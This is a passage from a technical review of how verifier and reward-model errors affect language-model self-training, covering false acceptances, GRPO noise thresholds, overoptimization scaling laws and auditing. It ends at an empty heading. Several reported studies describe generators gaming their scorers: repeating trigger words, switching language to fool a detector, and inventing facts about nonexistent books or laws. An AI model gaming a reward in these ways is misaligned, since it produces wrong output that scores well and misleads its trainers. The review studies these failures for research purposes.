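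Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a judge that did well on a fixed test but hardly distinguished between the samples it scored in training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions with GRPO, drawing four answers per question and scoring each against a list of criteria. Some judges wrote a verdict on each criterion. Others were probes, small classifiers that read a frozen language model's internal state and estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion.

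The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on a fixed set of answers, measured by macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. The next two columns describe the judge's scores for answers that the generator wrote late in training. The last column is the trained generator's score on 100 held-out questions, graded by GPT-4o. The untrained generator scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Average spread within a group | Groups with all four scores above 0.95 | Trained generator |
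|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 0.835 | 0.032 | 12.5% | 0.643 |
| 8-billion-parameter probe | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 100% | 0.506 |
| 8-billion-parameter written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.102 | 12.5% | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge trained the weakest generator of the three. Xie and colleagues suggest that its near-constant scores varied too little for GRPO to learn much from. The evidence for this is thin, because they examined only eight groups of answers per judge, all from step 800, the checkpoint used for the comparison. By then the generator may have learned to write whatever the probe scored highly. GPT-4o gave a 0 to one of its answers, which contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. The lack of spread could therefore be a result of bad training as well as a cause of it.

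The usual form of GRPO would scale even a spread of 0.0005 up to the same size as a large one. If Xie and colleagues used that form, the generator still received substantial updates, but the score differences behind them had probably stopped reflecting quality.

The effect on selection depends on when the judge became saturated. If the 8-billion-parameter probe still separated the starting generator's answers well, its higher accuracy could have made it the better scorer for a single round. Xie and colleagues did not report the spread of scores at the start of training.

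One remedy is to show the judge all the candidates together. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with scoring each candidate separately, using seven machine translation test sets.

| Judge | Top marks, judged alone | Top marks, judged together | Ranking accuracy, alone | Ranking accuracy, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% | 56.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% | 51.7% | 67.7% |

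The accuracy figures are averages over the six sets that did not use Gemini's own labels. A tie counts as an error unless the two translations are equal in quality, so part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties. Fewer ties still help selection. On the test set where Gemini gave the most top marks, its best-of-N picks could average at most the 68th percentile when it judged each translation alone. When it judged them together, the limit was the 80th percentile on its worst set.

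Yang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to judge translations in groups. Its scores are relative to the group, so they suit best-of-N and preference pairs but not a fixed cut-off across prompts. They trained the model on groups of two to four translations and warn that it may be less accurate on much larger ones. A developer who draws 16 samples might therefore have to judge them in smaller groups and then compare the winners.

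## False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it lets a wrong answer into the training set, and a false rejection when it leaves a correct one out. The two need not do equal harm. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* has the cleanest test of the difference, because it changed which of the generator's samples reached the training set and kept almost everything else the same.

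### Two checks on the same games

The generator in their main experiment was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It had to turn a one-paragraph brief into a complete project for the game engine Godot. A project contains configuration files, scenes and scripts, and a single script the engine cannot read breaks it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 111 reference projects from ten families of game. They tested it on 25 briefs from four other families: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter.

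In each round, the generator wrote eight projects for every training brief. A strict check launched each project and accepted it only if it started without errors. The researchers added at most two accepted projects per brief to the reference projects and retrained the generator from the original base model.

| Stage | Newly accepted projects | Held-out projects that launch | Held-out briefs solved within 32 attempts |
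|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | | 8.8% | 84% |
| Round 1 | 67 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Round 2 | 123 | 30.9% | 100% |
| Round 3 | 186 | 42.2% | 100% |

They then repeated round 1 with a lenient check, which only opened and closed each project. It accepted 887 of the first generator's 888 projects, although only 73 passed the strict check. They again trained on 67 accepted projects, but this time 54 of them failed the strict check. The launch rate afterwards was 8.6%, no better than before. They ran the lenient check for only one round, so the fair comparison is with 13.6%, not 42.2%.

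Two more controls also added 67 projects each. Adding exact copies of reference projects lowered the launch rate to 5.6%, so the gain did not come from extra training on good examples. Adding accepted projects from a later generator raised it to 22.4%, compared with 13.6% for accepted projects from the first generator. Both batches had passed the same check, so they must have differed in a way the check does not measure.

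A project can also launch without following its brief. An AI judge that played no part in training found that the number of projects that both launched and followed their brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 over the three rounds. This is a real improvement, but the launch rate overstates it. By these figures, the share of launching projects that followed their brief fell from 57% to 34%.

### What a wrong program costs

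The lenient check accepted so many broken projects that the experiment cannot show how much harm a moderate error rate would do. To measure that, the researchers used APPS, a collection of programming problems with unit tests. Their generator, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, initially solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems.

They built five training sets of 1,300 programs each, all written by the generator. Every set covered the same problems, with the same number of programs for each problem. The sets differed only in how many correct programs they had replaced with wrong ones for the same problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests. Matching the counts matters because a stricter verifier normally also returns fewer samples, which makes its effect on quality hard to separate from its effect on quantity.

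| Precision of the training set | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 7.39 | 6.32 | 5.37 | 3.59 | 1.89 |

These are averages over 23 training runs. Each gain is within 0.2 points of the gain from a fully correct set multiplied by the precision, so a half-correct set gives about half the gain.

The straight line might suggest that wrong programs are merely wasted places in the training set. A further experiment, with 944 places, suggests that they do active harm. The researchers compared three sets with one that held 944 correct programs:

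| Training set | Accuracy compared with 944 correct programs |
|---|---|
| 708 correct programs, some copied to fill all 944 places | +0.40 points |
| The same 708 programs, no copies | −0.91 points |
| The same 708 programs and 236 wrong ones | −2.17 points |

Neither of the first two differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding the 236 wrong programs to the 708 correct ones lowered the generator's score by about 1.3 points, even though it trained for more steps.

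The researchers also tried selection rules closer to what a developer might use. Training on programs that passed every test raised accuracy by 5.15 points. Training on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.11 points, and training on programs that had valid syntax but failed some test left it unchanged. These comparisons exaggerate the harm of a lenient rule, because a real one would also accept programs that passed every test. When the researchers added those programs to the group that passed at least half, accuracy was only 0.98 points lower than under the strict rule.

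### Hiding correct programs

To study false rejections, the researchers drew 48 programs per problem and again built training sets of 944 programs. For one set, they hid three quarters of each problem's correct programs and chose from the remaining correct ones. Accuracy changed by −0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to +0.63. For another, they replaced a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.58 points. Another set had half as many wrong programs, and the rest of its allowed errors were hidden correct programs. Accuracy fell by 0.87 points, about the drop expected from the wrong programs alone.

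If a problem has a dozen correct programs and the training set needs two, it hardly matters which two the verifier accepts. The count-matched design guarantees that enough correct programs remain after the verifier rejects some, but a developer has no such guarantee.

Suppose the generator solves a problem 10% of the time and the developer draws eight samples. A perfect verifier finds at least one correct program in 57% of such batches. A verifier that wrongly rejects three quarters of correct programs finds one in only 18%, so most problems of this difficulty drop out of the training set. Drawing 32 samples would raise that to 56%. False rejections do little harm only if the developer can draw more samples, and they do the most harm on hard problems.

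The experiment also treats all correct programs for a problem as interchangeable. A real test suite might reject every correct solution of a particular kind, such as those that print their output in an unusual format, and the generator would then never train on that kind.

More samples helped only with a strict check. With a training set of 900 programs, going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points when the rule required programs to pass every test. When the rule accepted partly correct programs, it added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Eight samples with the strict rule beat 32 with the partial one by 1.78 points. The comparison is biased toward the strict rule, because the partial rule excluded fully correct programs, so extra samples could only add more wrong ones.

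### When strict tests discard too much

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, found that a strict rule can work worse than a looser one. Their experiments are a form of distillation, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written mostly by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote the unit tests. With 70,000 solutions in every training set, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests usually gave better results than requiring them to pass every test.

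On a difficult coding benchmark, reducing the share of tests a program had to pass from 100% to 70% lowered the score by half a point when the tests were basic, but raised it by about one point when the stronger model had written more thorough tests aimed at edge cases. Failing one of several demanding tests is weaker evidence against a program than failing one of a few easy ones.

Human programmers reviewed 300 samples and judged only 21% of the model-written test suites both correct and complete. Most of the others were correct but missed cases. Of the programs that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers.

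Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but its accuracy fell again with three or four tests. Stricter testing also removed hard problems from the training set faster than easier ones. In a separate comparison, a model trained on a set with 40% hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on a set with 20%.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with the APPS experiment. The researchers there fixed the number of programs per problem, so false rejections could not remove hard problems as they could when Gureja and colleagues fixed only the total number of programs. When Gureja and colleagues trained on the same 41,000 problems with either a solution that did well on the tests or one that did badly, the better solutions led to a score 3 points higher. Correct solutions are still better training data than wrong ones, but a developer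 who keeps only solutions that pass unreliable tests may end up with easier problems.

### Better tests

A developer can improve the tests instead of adjusting the cut-off. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes why ordinary tests let wrong programs through. A slow program that adds up path lengths in a tree may finish quickly on random trees, which tend to be shallow. It runs out of time only on a tree that forms one long chain, which a random test is unlikely to include.

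They had GPT-4o write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs designed to make slow or careless solutions fail, and ran human-written solutions to get the correct outputs. They then compared the new tests with those in TACO, an existing dataset, on programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Tests | Precision, all problems | Recall, all problems | Precision, hardest problems |
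|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
| New tests | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of correct programs that pass the tests. The new tests accepted fewer incorrect programs and rejected fewer correct ones than the old tests. On the hardest problems, more than four out of five programs that passed the old tests were wrong.

He et al. cite an estimate that 60% of the programs that pass APPS tests are wrong. This estimate covers the whole dataset. The precision experiment used only the introductory problems, for which the rate may differ, but a training set at "100% precision" may still have contained many faulty programs.

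He and colleagues tested what the filter adds to self-training. They drew five answers per problem from Qwen3-4B and kept 4,989 problems with at least one program that passed the new tests and at least one that failed. They then fine-tuned the model on one answer per problem and tested it on 105 problems.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Programs that failed | 34.0% | 54.9% |
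| Random programs | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Programs that passed | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Training on the programs that passed produced the best of the trained models, but its pass@1 was still lower than the untrained model's. Comparing it only with the model trained on random programs would have hidden this drop. The differences are also small, since one problem changes the score by almost a point. Training on random programs even gave a lower pass@1 than training on programs that had all failed.

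This experiment did not test selection with the older tests, so it shows that filtering helps, but not whether more accurate filtering helps more. In GRPO, training with the older tests lowered pass@1 to 37.0%, while training with the new ones raised it to 39.4% and raised pass@10 from 56.2% to 64.8%. Because the new tests improved both precision and recall, this comparison does not show which mattered more.

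### False rejections in online training

In online training, the verifier's output is used as the reward, so a false rejection makes the generator less likely to write the correct answer, rather than only withholding that answer from training.

If all eight answers in a group are correct, an exact verifier gives them the same reward and GRPO makes no update. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, that answer gets a weight of about −2.6 and the other seven get about +0.4 each. The generator then learns to avoid a correct answer and learns nothing useful. False acceptances cannot affect this group, because it contains no wrong answers.

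*The Verifier is the Curriculum* tests this by training the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 50 problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. In one set of runs the verifier accepted 25% of incorrect programs, and in another it rejected 25% of correct ones.

| | Exact verifier | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no update | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
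| True accuracy on training problems | 69.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

False rejections produced the most updates and the lowest accuracy in training, but the order was reversed under selection. On new problems, accuracy was 1.90 points lower with false rejections than with false acceptances. This result is less certain because the confidence interval, −5.08 to +0.96, includes zero.

### The threshold for learning

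Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how large the two error rates can get before online training fails. They assume that errors are random, so that the verifier accepts every correct answer with probability TPR and every wrong one with probability FPR. A correct answer then earns TPR − FPR more than a wrong one on average. GRPO divides this difference by the spread of the group's rewards, σ, so the average gap between the weights of correct and wrong answers is

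(TPR − FPR) / σ

If TPR exceeds FPR, training moves probability towards correct answers. If the two are equal, training favors neither correct nor incorrect answers, and if FPR is larger, the generator gets worse. The precision formula gives the same threshold for selection.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems for 1,410 steps, randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. The model initially solved 12.8% of the validation set.

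| TPR − FPR | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The paper's theory predicts that when the difference is positive, verifier errors change how fast a generator learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. The experiment ended with the noisy runs still behind, too early to show whether they would catch up. The theory also assumes no KL penalty. With one, a worse verifier leads to a lower final accuracy, however long training runs.

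In the two runs with a difference of 0.3, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances. The GRPO runs on APPS showed the opposite, but the formula can account for both results because the spread σ depends on how often the generator is right. At 12.8% accuracy, the gap between the weights is 1.56 for the verifier that only rejects wrongly and 0.68 for the one that only accepts wrongly. The order reverses at 50% accuracy. At 65%, with the 25% error rates from the APPS runs, the gap is 1.50 with false rejections and 1.70 with false acceptances. Neither research group tested this explanation, and the formula ignores effects specific to small groups of samples.

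For selection, those two verifiers with a difference of 0.3 are far from equivalent. On a problem that the generator solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier that never accepts a wrong program has a precision of 100%, and the one that accepts 70% of wrong programs has a precision of 17%. If the straight line from APPS held here, training on the same number of samples would produce roughly six times the gain with the first verifier. The first verifier would also need more than three times as many samples to find the same number of correct programs.

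### How much random noise can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GRPO on simple Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, each group of answers had a fixed chance of having all its passes changed to failures and all its failures to passes. With reversal rates of up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% that the model reached without noise. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be more than one point.

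Reversing a whole group is a mild error. It reverses the update exactly, so at a 20% rate the reversed updates cancel some of the correct ones and leave, on average, 60% of the original update. Errors that affect individual answers also scramble the order within a group. At a 10% rate, they lowered the final score from 88.4% to 86.3%, while group reversals lowered it only to 88.3%.

The researchers also drew new noise each time a prompt came up, so later updates could correct earlier ones. With a single round of selection, however, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts stays in the training set, and the generator imitates it on every pass.

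Results varied more when a real judge replaced the random errors. With a 30-billion-parameter model predicting whether each test would pass, the trained generator peaked at 87.1%, against 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. This fits the view that false acceptances are the main danger, but Plesner and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference in precision, because precision also falls when the generator writes fewer correct programs.

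### Errors that a generator can repeat

A judge's errors usually follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the prompt or the answer, such as a particular word. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an online method similar to GRPO. Training with an exact verifier raised both models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. They then built specific mistakes into the verifier.

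| Built-in mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

The models learned even with the verifier that rejected English. The smaller model switched to Chinese, and the larger one repeated certain English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify its output.

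The two trigger words show that some false acceptances can do much more damage than others. A model can open with "Certainly" and still work out the sum. In the "python" runs, the models instead wrote Python code and invented its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by comparing the true accuracy of answers with and without a trigger to the same prompt. A trigger that was common at the start and went with worse answers led to collapse, while one that went with better answers led to a plateau. Rare triggers that went with worse answers usually disappeared.

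The verifier's error rate before training did not predict any of this. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of nearly right numbers that the verifier accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true answer. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, but generators trained with it were worse, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and reaches the same conclusion more generally. Random errors mostly slow training, because the generator cannot learn what will trigger them. When it can find a trigger and repeat it, each false acceptance makes the next one more likely, so a low error rate at the start can grow until nearly every answer is a false acceptance. In one study the review describes, a judge scored phrases that introduce reasoning too highly, and 94% of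 the generator's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

Even when an error follows a pattern, a generator may be unable to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi also report a study in which incomplete unit tests accepted wrong programs for certain problems. The training reward rose by an extra 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the false acceptances did not spread over 800 steps. To exploit an error, a generator must also be able to write the output that triggers it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used a Qwen model, and most used online reinforcement learning.

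The same distinction probably matters for selection, though the APPS experiment did not test it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 answers are correct, and a verifier accepts those and 5 wrong ones. Precision is 80% whichever 5 they are. If the 5 mistakes are unrelated, they share little that the generator could learn. If all 5 contain the same trigger, the generator can learn to write that trigger in response to any prompt, which may be much easier than learning the skill behind the 20 correct answers. The trigger appeared in 5% of the generator's answers but appears in 20% of the training set. A generator that imitates that set will write the trigger more often, and the same verifier will then accept more wrong answers in the next batch.

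## Repeated rounds against the same scorer

By the second round, the generator has already been trained on samples the scorer selected. Using the same scorer to select from the generator's new samples compounds the effects of the scorer's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

### How selection adds up

Suppose a sample from the original generator scores no higher than some value with probability F. The best of N samples then scores no higher than that value with probability F^N. If training reproduces the best-of-N distribution exactly, a second round raises F^N to the power N, which gives F^(N²). Two rounds of best-of-N therefore equal one round of best-of-N², as Sessa and colleagues point out, and t rounds equal one round of best-of-N^t. Three rounds at N = 4 equal best-of-64, although the developer draws only 12 samples per prompt in total.

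The upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved for the KL divergence from the starting generator becomes

t log N − (N^t − 1)/N^t

After the first two rounds, each further round adds close to log N (1.39 for N = 4). The table shows the results of three rounds with N = 4, using either a perfect scorer or the toy scorer that orders the bottom half of answers correctly but reverses the top half. Percentiles are relative to the starting generator's answers, which average 50.

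| Rounds at N = 4 | Equivalent | KL bound | Average percentile, perfect scorer | Average percentile, top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 80.0 | 65.6 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.84 | 94.1 | 55.9 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | 98.5 | 51.5 |

With the flawed scorer, the first round brings a real improvement and the next two undo almost all of it.

If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a second round changes nothing, because after one exact round the generator writes only answers that the verifier accepts. In the earlier example, a verifier that accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones raised the share of good answers from 20% to 50%, and further rounds would leave it there. If the verifier instead makes independent errors at every check, each round multiplies the odds of a good answer by 4, and the share rises to 50%, then 80%, then 94%.

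Real training falls short of this arithmetic. One or two selected answers per prompt give the generator little information about a whole distribution, and training often stops before the generator fits even those answers. Under the strict launch check for game projects, the launch rate on new briefs was still rising in the third round. DPO does not train the generator toward the best-of-N distribution, so N^t is not a measure of how far DPO moves it. Restarting from the base model each round, as ReST-EM does, limits drift in the weights, but selection still accumulates across rounds because the new training samples come from the latest generator.

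### Overoptimization

Overoptimization begins where the score keeps rising but true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements, made with GPT-3 models. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each one. The two methods were PPO and best-of-N selection without training on the selected samples.

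Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with two curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the scorer's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4, and the gain falls to zero at a divergence of 16. Four exact rounds at N = 4 would go slightly past the peak. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so after six rounds the generator would still have 88% of the maximum gain.

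Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. PPO required far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe divergence limit for one method does not transfer to the other.

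*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO when quality is measured by GPT-4-judged win rates. A generator can therefore overoptimize a fixed set of preference pairs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain.

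Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. With M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, moving the generator further doesn't improve true quality and risks overoptimization. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns from data. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain in true quality by only 40%.

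They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trying values of N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, but a plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, and some of the benefit may come from that variety. The experiments covered best-of-N and a reweighting of existing samples, but did not train a generator.

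Quality can also level off instead of collapsing. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained generators with 1 to 2 billion parameters by an online method with a KL penalty. By the end, 41% to 66% of the rise in the reward model's score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. The gold score levelled off, which they attribute to the penalty. In best-of-64 selection, the unmatched share was 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

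### Why the scorer becomes less reliable

A reward model learns from a particular set of answers. As the generator changes, it writes answers outside that set, and patterns that held within it may no longer hold. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and selection will then make answers longer than is useful. They consider such failures the main cause of the decline, since independent, normally distributed noise would slow the gain but not reverse it.

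One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, the reward model chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it chose an answer about tornadoes, which it rated much higher but which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions were erratic, and the answer chosen from 30,000 samples had a gold score of 0.55.

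Repeated selection also concentrates existing errors, even when the generator writes nothing new. Recall the scorer that gives its top scores to the worst 5% of answers and ranks all other pairs correctly. Exact rounds at N = 8 have these effects:

| Round | Bad answers | Scorer's pairwise accuracy on the generator's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 55% |
| 2 | 96% | 93% |

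The scorer's accuracy recovers in the second round only because so few good answers remain for it to misrank. A developer who tracks that accuracy on fresh samples therefore also needs an independent measure of sample quality.

### Retraining the scorer between rounds

New comparisons between the current generator's answers can correct the scorer where its errors now matter. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal steps and retrains the reward model before each, the final gold score rises by

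βd log k

This assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up. A second step adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four iterations of PPO. Their generator had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters. In each iteration, the latest generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint.

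Training the reward model on comparisons from all iterations worked better than using only the newest comparisons or a mixed sample of constant size. The pooled set was also the largest, which may explain the better result. Averaging the reward models from different iterations did not match pooling the data at the smaller model size, but at 160 million parameters, combining their scores came close.

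The generator did best when each iteration started from the original fine-tuned checkpoint. When the researchers continued from the previous iteration's generator, it never recovered from early overoptimization. Its entropy fell, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth iterations. Starting from a blend of old and new weights improved results steadily but did not fix the worst runs. Even with the best choices, gains tapered off after three iterations, and some overoptimization remained.

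For selection, the same reasoning suggests rescoring old samples after each scorer update, because a restarted generator trained on the old selections would relearn the old scorer's mistakes.

### Reward models that learn from their own picks

New human comparisons are expensive, so researchers have tried using the reward model to label its own training data. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) first trained a preference model on half of the human comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries. The generator then wrote 64 summaries of each additional post, and the preference model picked the best and the worst. The researchers trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human-labelled pairs and these machine-labelled pairs.

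| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of best-of-64 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two samples, labelled by the preference model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best sample and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best sample and the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The win rate is how often a separate model, trained on held-out human comparisons, rated the picks above the starting generator's ordinary summaries. Labelling pairs of random samples did not help, because many pairs were close in quality, which made the preference model's labels less reliable. The best and worst of 64 samples usually differ enough for the label to be right.

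The reward model can still learn from this procedure, even though it adds no new human judgements. It is trained on answers from the generator it will later score, which the human dataset did not contain. It also learns from the preference model, which gives better judgements because it reads both summaries together. The preference model was already right on 72.5% of human comparisons, and the new reward model matched that figure while scoring each summary alone.

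Pace and colleagues proved that if the preference model's probabilities are within ε of the truth for every pair, its label for the best and worst samples is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. Overoptimization violates this condition because it involves large errors on extreme answers. If the preference model overrates long summaries, the best and worst of 64 will tend to differ in length, and the new reward model will be more biased toward length. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this up to N = 64. When they repeated the procedure on samples from the newly trained generator, best-of-N picks improved further, but the gains in accuracy on human comparisons shrank.

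In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) started with human labels for 15% of a dataset and had the reward model label the rest. They kept a pair if the model gave one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. When too few pairs qualified, they switched to pairs whose ratings differed by a large margin, and stopped when those ran out too. Performance rose by an average of 7.88% over the initial reward models and came close to that of reward models trained on all the human labels.

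Both methods apply what the scorer has learned to answers it has not seen. Neither can show that one of the scorer's confident judgements is wrong, because that requires a person, a test or a better model.

### Frequent audits

Auditing applies such outside judgement to only a small share of the samples. Wang and colleagues tested it in online training. Without auditing, their generators learned to produce whatever the reward model scored too highly. With one reward model, they invented details about nonexistent books, laws or towns in at least 97% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. With another, they left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

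An audited answer received its gold score instead of the reward model's score. It was also penalized in proportion to how far the reward model had overrated it, beyond a tolerance. The researchers varied how often they audited while holding constant the product of the audit rate and the penalty size.

| Share of answers audited | Fine multiplier | Win rate over the starting generator |
|---|---|---|
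| None | | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | no fine | 68.0% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in frequency. The researchers attribute part of this to the extreme updates that a rare, large fine produces. Best-of-N selection has no such updates, but the frequency of audits should still matter more than their severity, because a larger fine has no effect once an audited answer has lost first place. The researchers did not test this for selection in these experiments.

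Targeted audits, which checked answers that one reward model rated far above another, reached a win rate of 73.1%. But they covered 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, and each audit helped about as much as a random one. Two remedies that take less work than auditing did worse than no audit. A length penalty gave a win rate of 60.4%, and taking the lower of two reward models' scores gave 61.4%.

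### When the score itself collapses

The score itself can also fall during training, which overoptimization cannot explain. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competitive programming with a plain policy gradient, an online method, and a grader that marked each program right or wrong. In one run, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The same grader supplied the reward and measured accuracy, so the generator was not exploiting the grader's errors, and the type of task did not change.

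A KL penalty did not prevent accuracy from falling. In a series of 50-step runs, each starting where the last one ended, accuracy peaked near 100% in every run. But the third run ended at 22% without a penalty, 8% with a fixed penalty and 0% with a penalty that grew over time. Lin suggests that the penalty kept each new run close to the damaged generator it started from.

The result depended heavily on which checkpoint training resumed from. Twenty more steps from step 50 of the long run ended at 81%, while twenty more from step 150 ended at zero. Lin based a rule for chains of ten short runs on this finding. Each run started from the previous run's best checkpoint and could last at most three steps longer than the previous run had taken to peak, within fixed limits.

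| Method | Accuracy after ten runs |
|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 11.8% |
| Plain policy gradient, stopping early | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 20.7% |
| GRPO, stopping early | 17.0% |

The last figure averages three chains. Two beat ordinary GRPO, and the third dropped to zero in its final run. Runs still declined under GRPO, with an average gap of 16.5 points between a run's best and last measurements, compared with 17.6 for the plain method. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since the highest of many noisy measurements usually exceeds the last.

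The untrained model scored 25.0%, so by this measure none of the four methods improved it. But the measure may overstate the damage. After five runs of the plain method, accuracy on Python problems was 12.3% in a comparison with a larger model but 41.5% in a separate test.

If a correct program earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the plain policy gradient uses only correct samples, much as RAFT does. Imitation with very frequent resampling may therefore risk the same collapse. The collapse is weaker evidence about two or three rounds of selection, where the generator changes far fewer times.

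This kind of decline is also easier to catch because it shows up in the verifier's own results, so a developer can test each checkpoint on held-out problems and keep the best. Under overoptimization, the scorer's ratings keep rising while quality falls, so the developer needs an independent measure to find where quality peaked.

### Loss of variety

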